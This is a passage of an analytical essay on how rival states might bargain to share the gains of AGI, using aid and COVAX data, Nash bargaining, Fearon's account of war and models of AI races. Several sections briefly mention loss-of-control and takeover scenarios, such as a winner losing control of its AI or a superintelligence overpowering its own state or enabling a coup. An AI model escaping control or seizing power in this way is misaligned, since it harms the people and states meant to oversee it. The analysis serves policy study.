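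On the other hand, the share of income that donors give away could understate how much they care, because the recipients have incomes of their own. Suppose a rich country has an income of 100, a poor one has 5, and the rich country values the poor one's utility at 0.05 times its own. With logarithmic utility, the rich country would give nothing, since the poor one already has a twentieth as much. If the rich country's income then rose to 10,000 and the poor one's fell to 1, the rich country would give away about 475 with the same weight. So low aid budgets today are compatible with considerable generosity after AGI, if the gap between countries becomes much wider.

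Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, took account of differences in income. They simulated the world income tax that a planner who valued people of all nationalities equally would choose, and compared the resulting transfers with actual aid. They found that American policy implied a weight on a foreigner as low as 1/2000 of that on an American. In the AGI example, a winner with that weight would leave the loser with 5 units, half of what each power holds today.

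But the estimate combines how much the United States values foreigners' welfare with how much of each transfer it expects to reach them. A government that cared a good deal about foreigners but believed almost all aid was wasted would give just as little. Advanced AI could make it cheaper to deliver medicine or education directly, so the same government might give more without caring any more about foreigners.

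The weight also doesn't seem to be stable, as the recent cuts show. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Of the 34 donors, 26 cut their spending, and the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%, accounted for three quarters of the decline. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of national income on a slightly different measure, and to 0.21% by 2028. Donors' incomes are still growing, so aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 if they had held it at its 2025 share of income.

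The Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* attributes part of the fall in aid to the reversal of exceptional increases in spending on refugees, Ukraine and COVID-19 vaccines, but notes that the OECD attributes the largest part of the 2025 decline to cuts in core aid budgets. A state that signed no treaty because it trusted a rival's kindness would be relying on whichever government held power there when the race ended, and one election could bring in a much less generous government.

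Aid is also poor evidence of how much rivals care about each other. The United States and China are each other's main competitors in AI, and neither is a poor country asking for help. The relevant weight for a treaty between them is the one each puts on the other, which could be negative even if both were generous to poor countries. EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) reports that world military spending has reached a record $2.9 trillion. That is more than 16 times the donors' aid, but we can't infer the weight from it either, because states arm out of fear of each other as well as dislike.

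### What happened to the vaccines

COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and distribute them worldwide, resembles an AGI treaty more closely than aid does. Governments joined it before anyone knew which vaccines would work. *A new definition for global bioethics* reports that about 190 countries took part and that COVAX aimed to provide 2 billion doses to rich and poor countries by the end of 2021.

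Rich countries supported COVAX while making their own deals with manufacturers. They had 14% of the world's population but reserved more than half of the doses. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) found that COVAX delivered 910 million doses in 2021, less than half its target, and that 543 million of those were donations. By 15 February 2022, high-income countries had vaccinated about 78% of their people and low-income countries about 11%, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

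The same study estimates that donations made up about 2.5% of all the vaccines that countries obtained. That is roughly ten times the share of national income that donors give in aid, but vaccines are an unusual good for measuring altruism because their value at home falls so sharply. Once a country has vaccinated everyone who wants it, another dose is worth almost nothing there, so even a slightly altruistic government should give it away. Before that point, some of its own citizens could die because it gave doses away. A winner with 10,000 units would be closer to the country with spare doses, which is a reason to expect it to give more readily than governments did in early 2021.

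Hoarding vaccines isn't clear evidence of indifference either. *More Pain, More Gain!* reports that several governments ordered enough to immunise their people several times over, but they did so before regulators had approved any of the vaccines. They ordered from several manufacturers partly to insure against one of them failing. Rich countries could buy this insurance by themselves, so they had less need of a common pool, which was a problem for COVAX. A state that could reduce its risk of losing the AGI race by other means might likewise see less need for a pooling agreement.

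The donations were not all altruistic, either. According to *Charity or empowerment?*, China gave mainly to allies in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, India sought influence in the Asia-Pacific region, and Russia favoured countries willing to buy its Sputnik vaccine. The record suggests that governments will share a valuable technology once their own people have enough of it, and that they often want something in return. During the pandemic, people died while waiting for surplus vaccines. A country that lost an AGI race might also need help before the winner felt secure enough to be generous.

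### Caring about people and caring about their government

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes two motives for sharing AI as altruistic. One is inclusive economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could help them, but its benefits might go mainly to rich countries. Automation could also remove the advantage that poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. The other motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. If a country depended on foreign AI for critical services, the supplier could demand political concessions, much as oil exporters do today.

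These motives would lead a state to share different things. A winner that wanted foreigners to prosper could send money or provide cheap AI services while keeping control of the technology. To support their self-determination, it would have to share computing power, data and expertise, which would also give the recipients more power. The paper warns that benefit sharing could make poorer countries more dependent, for instance if they planned around promised benefits and the supplier then withdrew them.

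Both motives concern low- and middle-income countries. When the paper discusses sharing with competitors, it gives a strategic reason: a dominant United States might offer limited benefits to reassure rivals that their basic economic and security interests were safe. (Other strategic uses include paying states to follow safety rules.)

The difference between helping people and empowering their government matters most between rivals. An American president might want Chinese families to be healthy and rich but the Chinese state to be weak, and a Chinese leader might feel the same about America. The single weight a doesn't capture this difference because it treats the other country as one recipient. Becker's analysis of "merit goods", which are goods that a giver specifically wants someone else to have, fits better. For example, parents may pay for their children's education but not for whatever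 the children would choose. A gift larger than what the recipient would have spent on those goods is worth less to the recipient than the same amount in cash.

A winner with such preferences might give its defeated rival medicine, food and housing but still refuse it computing power or a vote on how to use AGI. The rival's citizens might be content with that, but its government, which would have to sign the treaty, probably would not be.

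## What if one side thinks it is ahead?

Most of the bargains discussed so far have been between states with an even chance of winning. A state that thinks it is ahead will want better terms, and new results in AI may change who leads while the two sides are still negotiating. They may also disagree about how likely each side is to win.

### What a lead does to the bargain

With logarithmic utility, racing has an expected utility of 4p for a state with a chance p of winning. Its certainty equivalent is therefore 10^(4p) units, and its rival's is 10^(4(1 − p)). Forethought subtracts both from the total to find the surplus:

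surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the laggard accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 (98%) |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 (94%) |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 (84%) |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 (60%) |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 (37%) |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 (9%) |

Each extra 10 percentage points in the leader's chance of winning multiplies the smallest share of the prize it would accept by about 2.5. The laggard's minimum share also falls, but it is already so small that the drop leaves almost nothing extra to offer the leader. Some deal remains possible until the leader is about 99.999% sure of winning, although at 99% it would insist on at least 91% of the prize.

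An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.7. The leader accepts it if 4p is no higher than that, so an even split suits both sides only if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The range is narrower for less cautious states. With square-root utility, the leader refuses an even split once its chance of winning passes about 70%. With γ = 2, it accepts an even split until its chance reaches about 99.99%.

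### Why the surplus tends to shrink

Forethought argues that both states should want to sign early, whoever is ahead. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally, the odds have no predictable trend. Suppose they put the leader's chance at 80%. If they expected next year's news to raise it to 90%, they would already have put it at 90%. News can move the estimate either way, but the average of the possible future estimates equals today's. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.
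2. The surplus is a concave function of p, so it loses more when the odds move away from even than it gains when they move the same distance back. From 80%, a move to 90% costs 2,392 units of surplus, while a move to 70% adds only 944.
3. If the two moves are equally likely, the expected surplus next year is about 7,685 units, compared with 8,409 today.

The leader may still prefer to wait. Suppose the two states always give each side its minimum and split the surplus equally. At 80%, the leader would get about 5,790 units today. Next year it would get either 6,990 or 5,310, for an average of 6,150. Because the leader dislikes uncertainty, it values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,090, which is still more than today's offer.

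The laggard can solve this by giving the leader a larger share. The laggard would get 4,210 units today, but waiting is worth only about 3,760 to it. If it gives the leader another 375 units now, the leader gets about 6,165 and the laggard about 3,835, and both prefer this to waiting.

The joint gain from signing early is only about 150 units in this example, much less than the expected fall in the surplus. A treaty signed next year would still divide the full 10,000 units, so signing early only removes the risk that the terms will change. The states would lose much more by delaying if they might then never sign, because racing at 80% odds is worth only 1,585 units to the leader and 6 to the laggard.

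### Where in the range would they settle?

At 90% odds, the leader would accept any share from 40% up, and the laggard would accept almost nothing. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to predict where two such parties will settle. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then set some conditions for a reasonable result:

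- The parties don't choose an agreement if another would make both better off.
- If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally.
- Removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.
- Measuring either side's utility on a different scale doesn't change it either.

Only one rule satisfies all of these. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility over having no deal. If one state receives x units and the other the rest, they maximise

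[u₁(x) − d₁] × [u₂(10,000 − x) − d₂]

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of racing. When both sides value money linearly, this gives each the same profit.

If utility is logarithmic and the leader has a 90% chance of winning, both sides would accept an even split, but we shouldn't expect them to agree on one. The Nash bargaining solution gives the leader about 88% of the prize, compared with about 78% at 80% odds and 69% at 70%. Since these shares rise almost linearly with the odds, a leader who expects to bargain this way gains very little on average by waiting. Because it dislikes uncertainty, it would sign today without a side payment. Whether the leader holds out therefore depends on how it expects the two sides to divide the surplus.

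The Nash solution also tends to give more to the party that is less afraid of risk. The table shows what a state with logarithmic utility would get, at even odds, when bargaining with rivals that have different preferences.

| Rival's utility function | Rival's γ | Share of the state with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 14% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 22% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50% |
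| Reciprocal | 2 | 97% |

If a treaty gives 60% to a state with linear utility and 40% to one with logarithmic utility, changing the split to 80–20 triples the first state's gain over racing, from about 1,000 units to 3,000. The second state's gain falls by only a fifth, from 1.6 to 1.3 in logarithmic utility, because even 20% gives it most of what it cares about. The product of the two gains more than doubles, so the Nash solution favours the change. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) gets a similar result from a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be and greater toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The side that is more afraid of a breakdown settles for less.

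Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that risk aversion weakens a Nash bargainer only when it applies to gambles that include breakdown or similarly bad outcomes. A government might strongly prefer a sure 5,000 units to a gamble between 3,000 and 8,000, yet still bargain hard because it has little fear of defeat. A leader willing to risk national ruin would therefore have an advantage.

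Caution can help a state get better terms if the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that when an agreement might leave one party worse off than no agreement, that party gets better terms the more risk-averse it is. An AGI treaty could carry this risk if a state that signed cut back its own project and its rival then cheated. A cautious state would need to be promised a larger share to make up for the danger.

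There is also some doubt about what the standard result measures. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) find it odd that attitudes to risk should affect how two cautious people split a dollar, since the split they agree on is fixed and neither takes any risk. Expected utility theory uses one curve to describe both how much someone dislikes risk and how quickly extra money loses its value to them. When Volij and Winter separated the two, using a theory in which every extra dollar is worth the same, risk aversion no longer affected the split between two cautious bargainers. But the alternative to an AGI treaty is itself a gamble, so a state that disliked risk would have a weaker position under either theory.

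### When both sides expect to win

All of this assumes that the states agree on the odds. Suppose each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, each insists on at least 3,981 units. Together they need 7,962, which leaves 2,038 to bargain over, and both would still accept an even split. With linear utility, each insists on at least 9,000 units. Together they need 18,000 but have only 10,000, so they are about 8,000 units short of a deal, compared with a single unit when they agreed on the odds.

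Caution can't secure a deal if both sides are too confident of winning. If two states with logarithmic utility each put their own chance of winning above about 92.5%, no split satisfies both. With square-root utility, the limit is about 70%. Overconfidence on one side alone is much less of an obstacle. A leader who expects to win with 95% probability would settle for 6,310 units, and a laggard who wrongly believes the odds are even would settle for 100.

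Disagreement also undermines the case for signing early. A state that is privately sure it is ahead expects its rival to find this out. With logarithmic utility, a rival whose estimate of its own chances fell from 90% to 10% would lower the minimum it would accept from 3,981 units to 2.5. If each state expects the other to be disappointed, both have a reason to wait.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) analyses the same problem in disputes that lead to war. Two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If the odds are even, each expects to gain $30 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it will win, each expects to gain $80 from fighting, so they can't agree on a split.

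Fearon considers three reasons why states might disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may be emotionally biased, for example by believing their own nationalist rhetoric. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because the world is complicated. Or each side may have private information. Only the last is compatible with strict rationality, because two perfectly rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate.

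Private information alone can't explain a failure to agree, though. A rational government that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning should be troubled to learn that its rival thinks the same, because they can't both be right and the rival may know something it doesn't. If they shared what they knew, they could agree on the odds and find a bargain that both preferred to fighting. Fearon therefore asks what stops them from sharing the information.

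### Why a state can't simply reveal its position

One obstacle is that each side can seek a better deal by overstating its chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, a state with a 90% chance needs at least 3,981 units to accept a deal, and one with a 95% chance needs 6,310. If a rival offered more to any state that claimed 95%, states with a much lower chance would claim it too, so the rival would ignore the claim even when it was true. A similar problem arose in July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warnings had little effect.

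Another obstacle is that proving an advantage can destroy it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. As Fearon describes it, the Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. They were willing to compromise, and a better-informed Russia might have been too. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its army, and Japan might have lost its chance of winning if it had revealed its plans.

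A government with a secret lead in AI would have a similar problem. It could let its rival's experts inspect its best models and training methods, but the experts might copy what they saw. It might also want to look weaker than it is, so that the rival doesn't speed up its own project or attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information contributes to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, although it puts more weight on the difficulty of making binding promises.

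A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker state would find too expensive. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops. In an AI race, a government might build enormous data centres where satellites can see them. But such signals can make matters worse, because the data centres would also speed up the race.

States may also be unsure what the other side wants. Suppose both agree that the odds are even, and one of them can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It knows that its rival would accept just over 100 units if the rival has logarithmic utility, but would need about 2,550 if it has square-root utility. The low offer leaves the first state with nearly 9,900 units if the rival accepts, but leads to a race if the rival refuses. If the first state has linear utility, it should make the low offer when it thinks the chance of acceptance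 is above about 50%. If it has logarithmic utility, that threshold rises to about 94%. Fearon found the same trade-off in territorial disputes, where a larger demand gains more if the other side accepts it but raises the risk of war.

Using AI advisers or negotiators may not solve this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that these bargaining failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable systems may not prevent them by default. A way to prove a narrow claim without revealing anything else could help. Forethought suggests that AI could let states check each other's compliance with a treaty without passing on compromising information. A similar method might let a state prove that it was ahead without showing how it got there, but nobody has yet tested anything like this between rival powers.

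### The veil of ignorance

Uncertainty about who will win makes a bargain possible, and it may also make the terms fairer. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made this idea central to their accounts of morality and justice. They imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it, a condition Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Since no one can favour their own position, everyone has to consider how the rules would affect everyone else.

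Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Harsanyi, who used the idea in 1953 and 1955, thought they should treat every position as equally likely and maximise their expected utility, which leads to rules that maximise average utility across society. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought they should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. That leads to economic rules that favour the worst-off.

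In the AGI example, the two rules usually lead to the same choice. With even odds and logarithmic utility, an even split has an average utility of 3.7, compared with 2 for the race, and the worse-off side gets 5,000 units instead of 1. The rules can conflict if splitting the prize equally wastes some of it. Suppose an even split wastes a fifth of the prize and leaves each side with 4,000 units, while another treaty wastes nothing but gives the winner 7,500 and the loser 2,500. The average utility is 3.60 under the first treaty and 3.64 under the second, so the second is better by Harsanyi's rule, but the first is better by maximin because its worse-off side gets more.

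Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where they live, and an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn down the better job because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that was. A state that followed the rule would likewise take a guaranteed 2 units over a 99.9% chance of 10,000.

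According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin was rational under three conditions: people can't estimate probabilities, the cautious option gives them enough that they care little about getting more, and the alternatives could have outcomes they couldn't accept. He did not recommend it for everyday choices. He later said that the last two conditions mattered most, and he stressed that the choice of a society's basic structure is irrevocable. An AGI treaty could meet these conditions for a state that has modest aims and fears total defeat, but it would not for a state that wants as much of the universe as it can get.

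Real governments know their own values, wealth and allies, and roughly how their AI projects compare, so they are not behind a full veil of ignorance. Rawls's parties know nothing particular about themselves, not even their values, and so have no basis for bargaining. In Harsanyi's version, they know everyone's desires and circumstances, but not which person they are. Rawls worried that people who know their own strength will use their "threat advantage" to get better terms, which is roughly what the Nash solution describes. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives it 88% of the prize. The two states' average utility is then about 3.5, compared with 3.7 for an even split.

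Forethought gives another reason to sign while the odds are close to even. An early deal is more likely to spread power widely, which is valuable to someone who isn't sure which values are right. If a single autocrat controlled the future, there might be no other system to compare his with and nowhere to escape to. Forethought acknowledges that reading Harsanyi's result as an argument for maximising welfare is controversial, because adding up the utilities of different parties assumes that we can compare them.

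### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The same ignorance that makes an early treaty fair could also make it unwise. A decision can turn out badly without having been a mistake, as when someone insures a house that never burns down. Forethought is more worried about people who later realise that they reasoned poorly even given what they could have known at the time. Societies don't let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Similarly, a government that signs away part of the future before AGI exists may not understand the value of what it is giving up.

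Suppose a government believes it has logarithmic utility and accepts a treaty that gives it 200 units when the odds of winning the race are even. It thinks this is twice what the race is worth. Ten years later, better-informed successors conclude that they have far more use for resources than it realised, and that square-root utility describes their aims better. On that view, the race was worth about 2,550 units, so the treaty was a terrible deal from the start.

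A poor or desperate party may be especially likely to sell too cheaply. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A country with urgent debts might similarly trade its claim on AGI for aid today.

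As a safeguard, a treaty could let the parties cancel if they later find that one side seriously misjudged the deal. They could ask a future AI model, chosen in advance, to decide. Telling a real mistake from ordinary regret would be hard, because whoever wins the race will wish it had not signed and will have an incentive to call the treaty a mistake.

States could also sign for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one state is much stronger when an AGI treaty expires, it will get much better terms in the next one. Both sides would expect this and might race for the stronger position, which could destroy the first treaty as well.

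A cap on how much the parties can commit looks more promising. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests that nobody should be allowed to stake more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose two states with even odds agreed to pool 10% of the prize and divide it equally. The winner would end up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. With logarithmic utility, each state would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 for the race, and would get almost four fifths of the benefit of a full even split. The other 90% would stay uncommitted until people understood its value better, but the winner would own it by then.

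## Does the danger of a race make sharing more attractive?

In the examples so far, a race always ends with one power owning the 10,000 units. A race could also end in disaster for everyone, for instance if both sides skipped safety tests to save time and the winner lost control of its AI. A treaty that prevented this would leave more to divide on average, so it could appeal even to states that don't mind risk and don't care about each other.

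### The gain from avoiding a disaster

Suppose racing brings a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and pooling removes the danger. With linear utility and even odds, each side expects 0.9 × 5,000.5, or about 4,500 units, from racing. Pooling gives them 10,000 units to divide, about 1,000 more than their combined expectation from racing. In a safe race, pooling would leave them 1 unit short of that combined expectation. With the danger, both would accept any split that gives each side at least about 45%.

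With linear utility, the surplus from sharing is the same size whoever is ahead. A leader with a 90% chance of winning expects about 8,100 units from racing, and the laggard expects about 900. Together they still need about 9,000 to prefer sharing, but the leader now needs at least 81% of the shared prize.

For states with logarithmic utility, nearly the whole prize was already surplus. If they think a disaster is no worse than defeat, the 10% danger lowers each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to 63, which adds little to that surplus. The danger matters more to a confident leader. A state that is certain to win has no reason to share in a safe race, but with a 10% chance of disaster it would settle for 3,981 units, the same as in a safe race it had a 10% chance of losing. So two cautious states could each be certain of winning and still agree on an even split, which their overconfidence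 would rule out if the race were safe.

Only the danger that the treaty removes counts towards the gain. If a race carries a 10% chance of disaster and a joint project carries 8%, two states with linear utility gain about 200 units between them, not 1,000.

### How competition produces the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled why competitors might accept such risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out the version in which every team knows how capable the others are:

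- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- Seeing another team win safely is worth 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

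Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by 0.2, and the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − 0.2. Winning is then worth s − 0.2 to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s, so it will overtake if e × s is greater than 0.2. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below 0.2 ÷ e. The chance of disaster is then at least 80% when e = 1 and at least 60% when e = 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still stay ahead.

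The average danger depends on how close the competitors usually are. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 23% chance of disaster. Raising their enmity to 1 increases this to 42%, and having five teams instead of two increases it to 45%. (A leader might therefore share technology to keep laggards out of the race.)

*Racing to the precipice* also found, surprisingly, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that knew nobody's capability, including their own, would take every precaution, because a small cut in safety would rarely change who won. Once capabilities are public, the runner-up knows exactly how large a cut in safety would put it ahead. States that reveal their positions in negotiations can agree on the odds more easily, but if the talks then fail, they may face a more dangerous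 race than before.

### What a promise to share does to the race

Enmity in this model depends partly on what the loser gets, so a treaty can reduce it by giving the loser more. In the AGI example with linear utility, defeat leaves a state with 1 unit and disaster leaves it with none, so e is close to 1. If the winner has to hand over 40% of the prize, it keeps 6,000 units and the loser gets 4,000. A state then gets 2,000 fewer units from losing than from winning, and 6,000 fewer from a disaster, so e falls to one third. The table shows what happens when the leader is ahead by 0.2 and everyone expects the winner to share as agreed.

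| Share promised to the loser | Enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 80% | 2,000 | almost nothing |
| 10% | 0.89 | 78% | 2,025 | 225 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 70% | 2,250 | 750 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 40% | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| 44.4% | 0.2 | none | 5,556 | 4,444 |
| 50% | 0 | none | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The leader does best by promising the laggard 44.4% of the prize, even though it knows it is ahead and values every unit of the prize equally. Without the promise, it can win the whole prize only by running an 80% risk of destroying it. Small promises achieve little, because the laggard still has a lot to gain by overtaking. Under these assumptions, any leader whose advantage is less than 1 gains by promising just enough to make the race safe. A leader with a larger advantage can take every precaution and still win, so it has no such reason to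 share.

Bova and colleagues studied a similar promise by companies. Under a *windfall clause*, which other researchers proposed in 2020, AI developers commit to giving a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. Rivals don't receive the money, but the clause still narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner and the losers all benefit from the donations to the extent that they approve of the causes.

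In the paper's main example, two firms have an enmity of 0.5. Without a windfall clause, the race has a 77% chance of ending safely. A safe ending is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, so each firm expects about 0.58. If both pledge the entire windfall, neither gains anything by hurrying, and the danger disappears. Both firms are then better off giving everything away if they value the donations at more than 0.58 on the same scale.

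Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to sign the clause when enmity is higher or there are more competitors. Firms also often find it easier to agree once everyone knows who is ahead, because they can then set the pledge just high enough to make the leader act safely. Firms that had signed earlier would have little reason to abandon the clause at that point, although the leader would want to reduce the pledge. The clause would take effect only if every competitor joined, to keep firms from waiting for others to sign.

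The model is about firms, but its reasoning is also relevant to treaties that pool only the proceeds of AGI. Two governments could keep separate national projects and still make the race safer, provided each believed the other would share the proceeds.

### When the threat of ruin deters nobody

Investors who are unsure about a new technology often do best by waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are accelerating instead, even though many people involved acknowledge that AGI could end in catastrophe. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost and takes most of the prize. The chance of a safe outcome depends on how long the states have spent on safety research, and a disaster harms both equally.

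Suppose the prize is 10,000 units, the loser of the race gets nothing, deployment costs 100 units, and AGI is 90% likely to be safe. In a disaster, each state would lose 100,000 units, ten times the prize.

- The state that deploys first expects 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 − 100 = −1,100.
- The state that comes second expects −0.1 × 100,000 = −10,000.

Both would be better off if nobody deployed. But if one of them is going to, being first is worth 8,900 units more to each than letting the other go first. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever is first, so making the disaster ten times worse would not change that difference. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations like this, where deploying is a bad investment but each side has a strong incentive to do it.

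Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that refrains from striking first can expect to avoid the war. The worse the war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. But refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a country from a rival's mistakes.

If the states share the prize equally, the first state expects −5,600 units and the second −5,500, so neither gains by hurrying. But deployment costs so little relative to the prize that the loser's share would have to exceed 49.4% to remove the incentive to go first. The 44.4% in the earlier table was enough because a laggard that overtook by cutting corners also made a disaster more likely, whereas in Tan's model the danger at any given moment is the same whoever deploys.

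Tan also suggests making whoever deploys first liable for a disaster, for instance by requiring it to post collateral. In this example, the extra penalty would have to be 89,000 units, almost nine times the value of the prize, to remove the incentive. No state could put up that much, and a sufficiently bad disaster would leave nobody to collect it.

The cancellation depends on each state assuming that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If each were confident that the other would wait, it would compare −1,100 with 0, and the size of the disaster would affect its decision again. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change what the first and second states receive. Other researchers are more optimistic, and the disagreement is about what a state would gain by racing while its rival held back.

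### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to break any promise of restraint, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a *stag hunt*, each side does best if both hold back. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others will go for the stag, while one who expects them to wander off will settle for a rabbit. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes in a stag hunt.

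Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". People want to race because they assume that the first superintelligence would overpower any rival's armed forces, and the paper draws three conclusions from that assumption. A nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to fail might attack the leader's data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to carry out a coup, so an American victory might end American democracy.

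Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back should hold back too, because 10 is better than 2. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough.

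This low figure depends on defeat being only slightly worse than a mutual race. If a state that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 0, it needs to be 58% sure that its rival will hold back too. Fear of losing can therefore greatly increase the trust states need, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose partner complies won't lose whether it cheats or complies.

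Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will keep building. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

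*Which payoffs decide?*

Return to the treaty that divides 10,000 units equally, and suppose one side could secretly build AGI first, with some chance of a disaster. It is sure to win if no disaster occurs. Complying is safe and yields 5,000 units. If the state thinks a disaster is as bad as defeat, the danger has to exceed the following levels before cheating stops being worthwhile:

| Utility function | γ | Danger needed to deter cheating |
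|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 30% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 7.5% |
| Power function | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 0.01% |

Below these levels of danger the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above them they are in a stag hunt. At a 10% danger, two states with linear utility therefore have a reason to sign the treaty but not to keep it, while two states with logarithmic utility would have a reason to do both.

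*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a related calculation for a treaty banning superintelligence, in response to two sceptics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks arms control would be unstable because states would be too tempted to break the agreement and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. Ash concludes that the risk of disaster would deter a state only if it were well above 50%.

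That is roughly right if a disaster is only as bad as victory is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, a danger of more than 10% makes the situation a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a danger of more than 1% is enough. If utility is linear, a treaty to share AGI safely and equally halves each of these thresholds, because a state that complies gets half the prize instead of nothing. So if the common project is safe, an agreement to share may be easier to keep than an agreement to build nothing.

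But these calculations assume a cheating state runs the same risk after its rival has stopped. It might take its time, since nobody else is close behind. If the danger came mainly from haste, slowing down would reduce it and make cheating attractive again. Secrecy would tend to raise the danger, though, because a state hiding a project may have to hurry before its rivals find out.

### RAND's models of a race

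*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, showed that either game is possible. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first, x, is less than half.

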